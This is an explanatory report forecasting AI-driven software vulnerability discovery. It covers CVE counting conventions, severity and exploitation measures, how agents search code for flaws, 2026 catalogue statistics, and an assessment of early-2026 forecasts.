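# Forecasting how many software vulnerabilities AI will find in the next one to two years

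## What exactly is being forecast?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to make it do something its owner does not permit, such as revealing another user's files or crashing. Programmers introduce vulnerabilities by mistake, and people have searched for them for decades, either to fix them or to break into systems. In the last few years, people have also begun using language models to search. These models now find large numbers of flaws in real software, and yearly additions to the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026.

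A forecast for December 2026 to the end of 2028 depends on what is counted. A model's report of a suspected flaw, a repair that reaches users and a break-in at a hospital can all be recorded as "vulnerabilities" in different statistics, and their numbers may grow at different rates.

The flaws are often small oversights. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a code library that nearly every major video service relies on. Part of FFmpeg numbers the pieces of each video frame and stores the numbers in a table, but the highest possible numbers don't fit in the table's entries. Ordinary video never reaches those numbers. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. It went undetected until Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic,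 found it in early 2026.

### How flaws get their numbers

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each flaw it lists a number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. Many are software makers, such as Microsoft, that number the flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, research groups or security firms.

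The forecast depends on how flaws are counted. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a CNA should give separate CVE numbers to flaws that developers can fix independently, and a single number when it is unsure. If a hundred products copy the same faulty code, they share one number. A flaw can get a number before a fix exists, but should not get one if the product was never publicly available.

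*Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists three stages for a CVE entry: reserved (a CNA has set the number aside), published (the description is public) and rejected (nobody should use the number any more). "Published CVE" means an entry in the published stage.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a second database built on this one, the *National Vulnerability Database*. It takes in every CVE, and for years NIST analysts tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each. They stopped trying to do this for every entry in April 2026. Submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, they still fell behind (NIST, 2026). NIST now prioritizes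 the entries it considers most important and no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one. Any chart of severity that spans April 2026 therefore mixes scores from two sets of scorers, and a change in the share of "critical" flaws around that date may partly reflect who assigned the scores.

### Severity, likelihood and actual attacks

The standard severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 or above is high, and 9.0 or above is critical. The score reflects the characteristics of the flaw, including the harm an attacker could do with it, but not whether anyone will try. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states, "CVSS is not a measure of risk." According to the same page, when a vendor announces a flaw but withholds all the details, NIST's analysts assume the worst and score it 10.0. This practice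 can inflate severity counts.

Likelihood has its own measure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will use a given CVE in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper by the system's makers, describes how they built the third version from 6.4 million observed exploit attempts. A 30-day figure is awkward for a two-year forecast, so *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) gives a conversion to one year:

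P(365 days) = 1 − (1 − P(30 days))^(365/30)

By this formula, a flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation in the next month has about an 11.5% chance over a year. This assumes that each month has the same odds and is independent of the others, which is only roughly true because attackers' interest in a flaw can rise or fall.

Many severe vulnerabilities are unlikely to be exploited. Empirical Security, a firm that helps build EPSS, reports in its post *EPSS V5 Is Here* that a company fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher would have to act on more than half of all published CVEs, though attackers will only ever use a small fraction of them.

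A known exploited vulnerability is one with evidence of use in real attacks. CISA keeps the best-known list, the KEV catalogue. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. An attempted attack counts as exploitation even if it fails or targets a decoy machine. Scanning for vulnerable computers and publishing code that demonstrates the flaw do not count. Firms such as VulnCheck keep their own lists, and the totals differ.

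"Zero-day" causes more confusion than any other term. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines it as a vulnerability with no publicly released fix. Google's threat analysts use it more narrowly, for a flaw that attackers exploited before a fix was public, and by that definition *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in all of 2025. Anthropic uses it for any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, and reported finding thousands in a few weeks of searching with Mythos Preview. Most of the gap between 90 and thousands comes from the different definitions, so a forecast of "zero-days" means very little unless it specifies which one.

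### How an agent looks for a flaw

A coding agent is a language model that reads code, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps without a person directing each one. Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure to look for bugs with Mythos Preview. They put the software and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet connection. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants got a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet got a 5. Separate copies of the agent then started on different files, the most promising first.

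Each copy of the model reads the code and identifies a possible flaw, such as a length the code never checks. It runs the program to test for the flaw, adds diagnostic code if the result is unclear, and either drops the idea or keeps investigating. At the end, it reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw, with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it. Another copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and worth attention.

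Much of this depends on repetition. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a former professional bug hunter, compares an earlier version of the procedure to pulls on a slot machine, because the model's output varies from run to run and a different starting file sends each run down a different path. Carlini and colleagues ran their search a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD. They found one serious 27-year-old flaw and had several dozen lesser findings, but they couldn't know beforehand which runs would succeed. So the number of findings depends on how many runs somebody pays for as well as on how good the model is.

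An early example of the testing step comes from Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability researchers. The team gave an agent called Big Sleep a recent change to the database program SQLite and asked it to look for related problems. The agent's first hypothesis was vague. Its first test failed because its copy of SQLite lacked a component, so it searched the code for a substitute and wrote a new test using that. The agent gave a precise account of the cause only after this test crashed the program, and the bug was slightly different from the one it had been looking for.

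Before agents, the main automated method was fuzzing: feeding a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing costs little to run and has found many bugs, but it doesn't take into account what the code is for. Google Project Zero fuzzed SQLite for 150 hours of processor time without rediscovering the flaw. Still, the team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as its agent did with the models of 2024.

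Human reviewers do understand the code. They trace outside data from where it enters a program to the obscure parts that process it, which may mean learning the internals of a font library. According to *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the shortage of people who can do this has protected software, because experts went after browsers and phones, where the rewards were high, and mostly left routers and printers alone. If that is right, much of what agents find over the next two years will be in programs that no expert has examined closely.

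### Finding a flaw and using it

Discovering a flaw is a separate skill from exploit development, which means building something that makes use of the flaw. Carlini and colleagues, for example, think the FFmpeg bug would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Using data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, Ablon and Bogart found that human experts took a median of 22 days to go from finding an exploitable flaw to having a working exploit.

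Models' skill at finding flaws and their skill at exploiting them can improve at very different rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at discovery in early 2026, but when Carlini and colleagues had it write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. On the same exercise, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. That ninetyfold increase was in successful exploits, and it is not evidence of a similar rise in the supply of newly found flaws.

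The mistake is easy to make because most available tests measure the second skill. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that they mostly grade exploit development. To measure discovery, it had to rely on counts of published flaws, which also rise when companies spend more on searching.

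### Five things to count

Suppose a foundation pays for AI agents to search an open-source library that reads image files for vulnerabilities, and someone counts the results a year later.

| Quantity | What it counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Suspected vulnerabilities that a model reports, before anyone checks them | 50 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | Findings that a working test or the maintainers show to be real | 30 |
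| Fixed vulnerabilities | Confirmed vulnerabilities that the maintainers have repaired | 18 |
| Published CVEs | Public entries in the CVE catalogue | 11 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities with evidence of use in real attacks | 1 |

Of the 50 reports, 20 are mistaken or describe a flaw that another report already covers, which leaves 30. The maintainers are volunteers and fix 18 of these. Four of the 18 are in new code that was never released, so they get no CVE number. Three others have a single cause and share one number. That makes 12 numbers, but two are still reserved, so 10 are public. Then a researcher publishes a flaw that the maintainers have not fixed, which brings the catalogue to 11, and attackers try to exploit one of them.

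A headline about this search could defensibly say either "AI found 50 vulnerabilities" or "AI found 11 vulnerabilities". The counts can also grow at different rates. If the foundation doubles its budget next year and gets 100 findings, the same volunteers may still repair only 18.

A quantity is also not always a subset of the one above it, because a CVE can appear without a fix, as in the example, and a fix can appear without a CVE entry. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that had a public advisory but no published record. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the thousands of potential vulnerabilities the team had found, so a count of repairs would have missed almost all of them.

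Published CVEs are a natural target for a forecast because the record is long and public, but they don't isolate the vulnerabilities that AI found. CISA says an entry must contain a number, a description and at least one public reference. None of these has to show whether a person or a model found the flaw, so a forecast of AI-found CVEs needs a separate estimate of AI's share.

### Growth and doubling time

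A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The usual way to express the speed is the doubling time, d. If the quantity stands at N0 today, then after a time t it stands at

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

with t and d in the same units. Take a search effort that yields 1,000 confirmed vulnerabilities a month. With a doubling time of 12 months it yields 4,000 a month after two years. With a doubling time of 6 months it yields 16,000. Halving d squares the growth factor, which is why small disagreements about doubling time turn into large disagreements about 2028.

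The formula gives a monthly rate, which is easy to confuse with a running total. In the 12-month case, the total over the two years is about 52,000, compared with 24,000 if the rate had stayed flat.

The formula can be rearranged to calculate a doubling time from past counts: d = t / log2(N(t)/N0). NIST's 263% rise in submissions means that there were 3.63 times as many in 2025 as in 2020, which gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025, which gives roughly 2.4 years. If a catalogue's intake then more than doubles within 2026 as a whole, the doubling time is under one year. Because d can change, forecasters who fitted the curve in March and in December would give very different numbers for 2028, even with the same formula and catalogue.

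Forecasters cannot tell from past counts alone which doubling time will hold, so they also look at what drives the counts. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, measure how capable models are. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. The cost per finding and the money available limit how much searching anyone will do. All three factors are most directly relevant to forecasting findings. Forecasting published CVEs requires further assumptions about how quickly people can check, repair and catalogue what the agents report.

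## How many vulnerabilities are AI models finding now?

Nobody has a direct count of the vulnerabilities AI models find, but people can count published CVEs. About 17,000 a month were published in October and November 2026, four times the January figure. Estimates of AI's share of them range from under 1% to more than half.

### The monthly series

The most convenient consistent series is Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which draws on the CVE Program's public records. It counts each entry in the month it was published, regardless of when someone found the flaw.

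| Month | CVEs published in 2025 | CVEs published in 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | 1.2 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 1.5 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 1.4 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 1.7 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 2.1 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 2.6 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 3.5 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 3.5 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 4.0 |
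| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 5.7 |
| January to November | 42,369 | 106,057 | 2.5 |

January 2026 had almost exactly as many entries as January 2025. The monthly count then jumped in March, slipped in April and climbed steeply until October. December 2025 added 5,432 entries, bringing that year's total to 47,801. The 2026 total passed that figure in August.

Growth has since slowed. November's total is only 1% above October's, but November had fewer working days, and CNAs publish mostly during office hours. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that only 8% of entries in the first four months of the year appeared on weekends. The catalogue added about 773 entries per weekday in October, 820 in November and 823 in the first four weekdays of December. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, also saw signs in early November that the flood of AI-prompted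 patches had peaked, according to a headline from The Register collected in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

This is weak evidence for a plateau. The dip in April 2026 lasted a month, and in 2025 the count fell 29% from October to November, then rose 81% in December. But the current growth rate is much less certain than the current level, and a forecast depends heavily on the period used to estimate growth. The doubling time was about three and a half months between April and September 2026, five months between January and November, and nearly a year using only the weekday rates for October and November.

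### Why the counters disagree

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study by Google's threat analysts, reports 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to a news story about it (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The January figure is 18% higher than Epoch AI's, and the August figure is 12% lower. Monthly disclosures slightly more than doubled over that period by Google's count and nearly tripled by Epoch AI's.

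A likely reason is the choice of date. A flaw that a company discloses in January may not get a catalogue entry until August, so it falls in January if counted by disclosure date and in August if counted by publication date. When cataloguers work through old material, counting by disclosure date gives higher totals for earlier months and lower totals for recent ones than counting by publication date, which is the pattern here. If this explanation is right, part of the steepness in the publication series comes from late cataloguing.

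The counters also disagreed about when the year's total reached 100,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 on the afternoon of 13 November. The next morning, the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's own total had been 93,450 four days earlier. The catalogue was growing by about 575 entries a day, or roughly 2,300 in four days, so VulnCheck was probably counting different things in its two totals. The larger total may include CVE numbers that have an advisory but no published record, such as the nearly 2,000 that Empirical Security counted in October. Epoch AI counted 100,928 entries in the 21 November version of the catalogue, about a week after the headlines.

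Other differences are smaller:

- **Unit.** The National Vulnerability Database reports submissions it has received, which need not match the entries published that month. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026) gives 6,304 submissions for March, compared with 5,923 published entries.
- **Withdrawals.** CNAs sometimes reject entries after publishing them. In early May, Gamblin counted 20,293 entries for January to April from the same public records that Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI's December version has 20,264.
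- **Incomplete months.** The security firm SOCRadar stays within about 5% of Epoch AI from January to July in *CVE trends* (2026) but is 14% lower for August, possibly because it tallied that month too early. Anyone who took Epoch AI's 21 November figure of 12,087 for a full month would have seen a 29% fall that never happened.

None of this changes the overall level much. For 2025, Trend Micro (2026) cites Gamblin's total of 48,185, which is within 1% of the totals from both CVE.ICU and Epoch AI. But a forecaster who takes January's count from one source and August's from another can get the growth rate badly wrong.

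### What the credits show

The most cautious way to measure AI's share is to count the flaws whose discovery is publicly credited to AI. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has done this since April. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) merges his list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a wider list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Together they contain 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance, equal to about 3% of the 34,903 entries the catalogue added in the first half of the year.

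Anthropic's share is smaller still. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted 442 CVEs attributable to the company by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. He searched CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's public ledger of its findings, and read advisories by hand to catch others. A plain keyword search would not have worked, because when VulnCheck first looked in April, 75 CVEs mentioned Anthropic but only 40 credited its researchers.

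Anthropic's own dashboard showed a higher figure of 733 on 2 November. That figure includes GitHub advisories as well as CVEs, so some of the 733 may have no CVE number.

Garrity's colleague Josh Bressers has a very different view of AI's importance. He told The Register in November that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", Cornelißen reports. According to Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, the firm claims that researchers found most of this year's flaws with AI's help.

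From January to November, the catalogue gained 63,688 more entries than in the same months of 2025. If AI caused just over half of that increase, it accounts for about 32,000 entries, or 30% of the year's total. If AI instead helped find just over half of all this year's flaws, the number is at least 53,000.

### How 3% and "a majority" can both be right

The credited count includes only cases where somebody said that AI was involved, and discoverers rarely say which tools they used. If AI helped find half of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, or about 17,500, then only about one in 16 of those AI-assisted discoveries was publicly credited to AI (1,061 cases).

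That is plausible because a public advisory can credit a person without mentioning AI. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) describes a flaw in ActiveMQ, a messaging program from the Apache Software Foundation. The researcher Naveen Sunkavally found it with Anthropic's Claude and called the work "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human." Without that remark, an outsider would have seen only a person's name on the advisory. "AI-assisted" is also a loose category, covering Sunkavally's division of labour, an agent that works alone, and a researcher who asks a chatbot to explain one function.

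Software companies disclose even less about flaws they find in their own products. CVEs in Google's Chrome browser rose 563% between January and mid-May 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. Garrity suspects that AI tools, including Anthropic's Mythos and Google's own models, caused the increase, but found no firm confirmation of which ones Google used. Google itself found most of the flaws fixed in one recent Chrome update, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026).

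Anthropic's ledger has the same gap. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to search important software for flaws. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and patch in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws have been verified through the project, about 290 times the number of CVEs that Garrity could trace to Anthropic.

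So the credited count is a minimum, and probably a very low one. Gamblin's statement in May that AI-discovered CVEs were below 1% of the total has the same weakness, since it appears to rest largely on public credits. This doesn't prove Bressers's figure of "a majority", which is an informed judgement from someone at a company that handles many incoming reports. An unlabelled flaw could have been found without AI. Surveying the discoverers would be a better test.

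### Asking the discoverers

Wordfence, a company that secures WordPress websites, pays researchers for flaws they find in WordPress software. In late November 2025 it began asking them whether they had used AI. In the first full week of tracking, 16% of reports involved some form of AI. By spring 2026 the share was about 66%, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). Wordfence pays the same whether or not researchers use AI, so they have no financial reason to misreport it.

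The number of reports also rose 453% from October 2025, so for every 100 reports Wordfence received then, it now receives 553. If AI's share went from 16% to 66%, AI-assisted reports rose from 16 to about 365 and the others from 84 to about 188. AI-assisted reports would then make up 77% of the growth.

This supports Bressers, with some caveats. The question covers any use of AI, so a researcher who found a bug by hand and had a model check the code would count as using AI. Reports are also not the same as confirmed vulnerabilities. Some of the growth may come from researchers switching programmes. In the first four months of 2026, Patchstack, another firm that catalogues WordPress flaws, published 43% fewer CVEs than a year earlier. Reports made without AI also more than doubled in this calculation, so either something else was drawing people to Wordfence too, or some researchers did not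 admit to using AI.

WordPress plugins are also unusual software. There are huge numbers of them, often from small developers, and a researcher can read many in a day. AI's share may be quite different for a database or an operating system.

### How much of the rise is old flaws with new numbers?

The main alternative explanation is that much of the increase came from cataloguing known flaws rather than finding new ones. A flaw that has been public for years can get its first CVE number in 2026 and be counted as a 2026 entry.

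Gamblin's analysis strongly supports this for the first four months of 2026. Entries from GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, rose 449%, from 785 in January to April 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. VulnCheck's rose from 26 to 837. Their combined increase of 4,339 entries was about equal to the net growth of the whole catalogue. Declines at Patchstack and at MITRE, the organisation that operates the CVE Program, roughly offset increases at other CNAs.

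GitHub has long published security advisories under its own numbering system. Gamblin attributes its growth to a larger staff and a campaign to give CVE numbers to advisories that lacked them. VulnCheck is a "CNA of last resort", which numbers flaws that no other CNA has claimed. Both activities can add CVEs without any new discoveries. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, similarly named backlogs and the general growth of software as causes alongside AI, and noted that many open-source projects were getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarize FIRST's account.

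GitHub says in *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) that private vulnerability reports, advisories from individual projects and requests for CVE numbers all rose at the same time. Private reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week by May, according to GitHub figures cited in Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*. Clearing a backlog of published advisories would not explain this increase in private reports.

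The new reports came from many people. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub wrote in April that the numbers of reporters and targeted projects had each more than doubled. No reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume. VulnCheck's growth may not be purely clerical either. Garrity says its reporting service received a flood of submissions that "started as slop" but noticeably improved over several months. Some of the spring increase was therefore new discovery, though we can't tell from these figures how much.

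### Can cataloguing explain the second half of the year?

On the available numbers, AI models account for only a small part of the increase in catalogue entries. The catalogue added 71,154 entries from July to November, compared with 18,779 in the same months of 2025. That is 52,375 more, or about 10,500 a month.

In the first four months of 2026, GitHub and VulnCheck together published about 1,290 CVE entries a month. If they had continued at that rate and all their entries had been old flaws, those entries would account for 12% of the later increase. If GitHub had instead published 4,000 old flaws a month, roughly the number of CVE requests it received in its record month of May, they would account for 38%. That is an unrealistic upper limit, because many of those requests came from new reports. The backlog is also finite, and Gamblin expected GitHub's growth to level off once the old advisories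 had CVE numbers.

People who receive and check vulnerability reports described sharply higher workloads at a CVE Program meeting on AI in July, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). They made up about half of the participants.

Other changes in cataloguing could still affect the totals. When the Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024, it began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes, and Epoch AI warns that this produced many entries in 2024 and 2025. If a large vendor adopted a similar policy in summer 2026, the monthly totals would rise just as they would if more vulnerabilities were being discovered. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that some of the 16 largest CNAs were publishing at a steady rate while others' rates had changed abruptly, so individual organisations' decisions may affect the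 totals considerably.

### Record patch days

Some of the abrupt changes are visible in single software updates. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one day each month. Its July release fixed a record 622 flaws, a surge the company credited to AI discovery. Oracle, which makes databases and business software, fixed 1,449 flaws in July, up from 309 in July 2025. The Next Web reported both totals. If all of these flaws entered the catalogue in July, the two companies accounted for about a fifth of that month's entries.

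A backlog at GitHub or VulnCheck can't easily explain flaws like these, because the vendors were issuing fixes for their own products. Oracle's count also rose over a longer period, from 376 CVEs in one quarter to 1,997 in the next, according to SOCRadar. Greig reports that Google's analysts also traced many of this year's disclosures to a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink.

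Patch days are poor evidence of a trend on their own, since a company can release months of work at once. Daily counts have the same problem. On 25 March the catalogue gained 619 entries, far more than usual, but 451 of them came from Patchstack, the Linux kernel project and Apple, which all happened to publish that day.

### A starting figure

Subtracting the entries that other causes would explain gives a rough estimate of AI's current contribution. The catalogue grew 20% between 2024 and 2025. If it had grown 20% again in 2026, it would have added about 4,800 entries a month on average. November's total was roughly 12,400 above that. Early in the year, extra cataloguing by GitHub and VulnCheck added 1,100 entries a month. Subtracting those too leaves about 11,300, or two thirds of November's entries.

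For January to November, the same method gives about 43,000 entries that AI helped find, which is 41% of the total and 68% of the increase over 2025. On this estimate, Bressers is right that AI drives most of the growth, but the stronger claim that AI helped find most flaws is true only of recent months.

This method could overcount or undercount AI-assisted CVEs. It attributes to AI every increase that has no other explanation here, including any caused by changes in vendors' numbering policies or by more people joining the search. But it attributes none of the ordinary 4,800 CVEs a month to AI, although Wordfence's figures suggest that researchers now use AI for much of that work too. A reasonable starting range for late 2026 is 8,000 to 14,000 AI-assisted CVEs a month, with a central estimate of about 11,000. The width of that range is a judgement, because no one has measured the two errors.

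## How did the forecasts made in early 2026 turn out?

The best-known forecast of CVE numbers comes from FIRST, the international association of security response teams. In February 2026, FIRST (2026) gave a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for the year. The catalogue passed that number in early September and will probably end the year with about twice as many. Forecasts by two security specialists who reasoned from what AI models could do look more accurate. Thomas Ptacek predicted a sudden change within months, and Roger Grimes predicted more than 100,000 CVEs.

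### What FIRST expected

FIRST's 90% interval for 2026 ran from 30,012 to 117,673, and FIRST described totals of 70,000 to 100,000 as "entirely possible". Its medians were 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, with an upper bound of nearly 193,000 for 2028. FIRST called this "continued growth", although its 2027 median is 14% below its 2026 median. At November's pace, the catalogue would add as many entries as the 2027 median in about three months.

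FIRST had some reason for confidence. It had forecast 41,000 to 50,000 vulnerabilities for 2025, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025). Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, gave the final count as 49,972 in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Other counts were about 48,000. FIRST reported an average error of 7.48% for its yearly predictions.

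Leverett was not entirely satisfied that the total had only just stayed within the range. Ideally, the catalogue would reach the median on New Year's Eve and the upper bound some time in the following year. So the team adopted a method that allows asymmetric intervals, which extend further above the median than below it.

FIRST's new 90% interval runs from the median divided by 1.98 to the median multiplied by 1.98, or roughly from half to double the median. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the forecast implies about a 10% chance of more than 100,000 CVEs and about a 31% chance of fewer CVEs than in 2025. The 31% seems high for a catalogue that had just grown by 20%.

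### Two different February baselines

News stories about the forecast also use a second February figure, 43,757, which is the sum of twelve monthly forecasts. Gamblin lists these forecasts and treats their sum as FIRST's prediction for the year. The 59,427 figure comes from the separate yearly forecast. The monthly forecasts implied that 2026 would have about 9% fewer CVEs than 2025.

Confusing the monthly forecasts with the yearly one makes the yearly forecast look worse in the spring than it was. By the end of April, the catalogue had 20,293 new entries, 46.3% more than the 13,873 in the monthly forecasts. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports this overshoot alongside the yearly forecast's median of 59,427, but the percentage doesn't apply to that median. Spreading 59,427 over the year in the same proportions as the monthly forecasts gives about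 18,800 entries by the end of April. The real count was only 8% higher, so nearly all of the yearly forecast's error came later.

### How the models work

FIRST's yearly forecast used a type of model called SARIMAX, which predicts a series of numbers mostly from its own past. Kanaparthy (2024), in *Predicting Monthly CVE Disclosure Trends for 2024*, applied the same type to monthly CVE counts. The long name (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variables) is a list of its parts. Leaving out the seasonal part, which compares each month with the same month in earlier years, a simple version is:

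change this month = a × last month's change + b × last month's forecast error + c × an outside variable + noise

A computer picks the values of a, b and c that best fit the historical data. Suppose a is 0.4, b and c are zero, and the count rose by 300 last month. The model predicts a rise of 120 this month and 48 the month after. The predicted growth soon shrinks to almost zero, even if the cause of the real growth is getting stronger.

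The outside variable could in principle represent AI. FIRST's model accounts for a change in how organisations published CVEs in 2017 and 2018, and models often do this with a variable that is 0 before the change and 1 after it. But estimating the effect of such a change requires data from both before and after it. In February 2026 there was almost no data from a period when agents were finding large numbers of flaws, so forecasters had no good way to estimate c.

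Exponential smoothing, the method behind the revised monthly forecast, is simpler. It keeps a running estimate of the current level and updates it with each new observation:

new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older counts lose weight in the model. With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 4,000, if the next three counts are 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, the level moves to 4,500, then 5,250, then 6,125. The basic method forecasts 6,125 for every later month, which is below the latest count. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, but they too can respond to a rise only after it appears in the counts.

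Both methods work well when the same kinds of people keep searching in similar ways, but they don't predict the arrival of a new kind of searcher.

### The revised forecast, month by month

In June, FIRST raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 vulnerabilities. This is close to the 65,632 that Gamblin forecast in early May by applying exponential smoothing to daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026. Gamblin had planned to use software that automatically selects a model from the same family as SARIMAX, but it wasn't available for the installed version of Python.

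The table compares the monthly forecasts with the entries that Epoch AI counted.

| Month in 2026 | February forecast | Revised forecast | Published CVEs | Published ÷ revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,782 | 5,326 | 6,824 | 1.3 |
| June | 3,655 | 5,498 | 7,815 | 1.4 |
| July | 3,821 | 5,761 | 9,756 | 1.7 |
| August | 3,750 | 5,499 | 12,252 | 2.2 |
| September | 3,690 | 5,736 | 14,922 | 2.6 |
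| October | 3,790 | 5,784 | 17,001 | 2.9 |
| November | 3,520 | 5,593 | 17,223 | 3.1 |

The revised forecast was nearly flat, as one would expect from smoothing, but the actual count tripled between April and October. The forecast was also out of date when FIRST published it. May's count was complete by mid-June, and it was 28% above the forecast.

The revised forecast of 5,499 disclosures for August was too low by a factor of between 1.9 and 2.3, depending on whose count is used. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 10,740. *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, a post from DefectDojo, which sells vulnerability management software, gives totals from the National Vulnerability Database that imply about 12,700.

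Gamblin stated the main assumption, that organisations would keep publishing CVEs as they had in the spring. The only risk attached to it was that the total might be lower if GitHub finished cataloguing its old advisories or VulnCheck's output levelled off. Gamblin also wrote, correctly, that AI-assisted auditing would probably become "structurally significant in H2 2026 and beyond", but did not include this in the calculation.

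### Will 2026 end inside the original interval?

The catalogue's total for the year will probably exceed the forecast's upper bound of 117,673, though not by much. It had 106,057 entries by the end of November, so it needs another 11,616 in December to reach the bound. December has 23 weekdays, and the catalogue has recently been adding about 820 entries per weekday. At that rate, it would pass the bound around 21 December and finish the year near 125,000. If publishing almost stops for the last few days of the year, the total would be nearer 122,000.

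To stay inside the interval, December's count would have to be about a third below November's. A holiday slowdown that large is possible, but the count rose sharply in December 2025.

A total this high was very unlikely under FIRST's model. Leverett told Computer Weekly there was a 10% chance of exceeding 118,000. A 90% interval usually leaves 5% on each side, so the 10% may have been the chance of the total falling either above or below the interval.

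The next table shows each error as a share of the real total, using 123,000 for 2026. The figure for 2025 is the midpoint of FIRST's range.

| Forecast | Predicted CVEs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST's range for 2025 | 45,500 | 6% to 9%, depending on the counter |
| Yearly median for 2026, February | 59,427 | 52% |
| Sum of monthly forecasts for 2026, February | 43,757 | 64% |
| Revised total for 2026, June | 66,000 | 46% |

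Four more months of data barely improved the forecast. The small error in 2025 was also a poor guide to the error in 2026, because the way people searched for flaws changed much less in 2025 than in 2026.

In February, FIRST promised quarterly updates, but the June revision appears to be its latest. DefectDojo was still comparing the year's figures with that revision on 27 October.

### Ptacek's step change

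In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, written in the spring, Ptacek predicted that coding agents would drastically change the practice and economics of exploit development "within the next few months". He expected a sudden change, after which a substantial amount of high-impact vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking it to find flaws.

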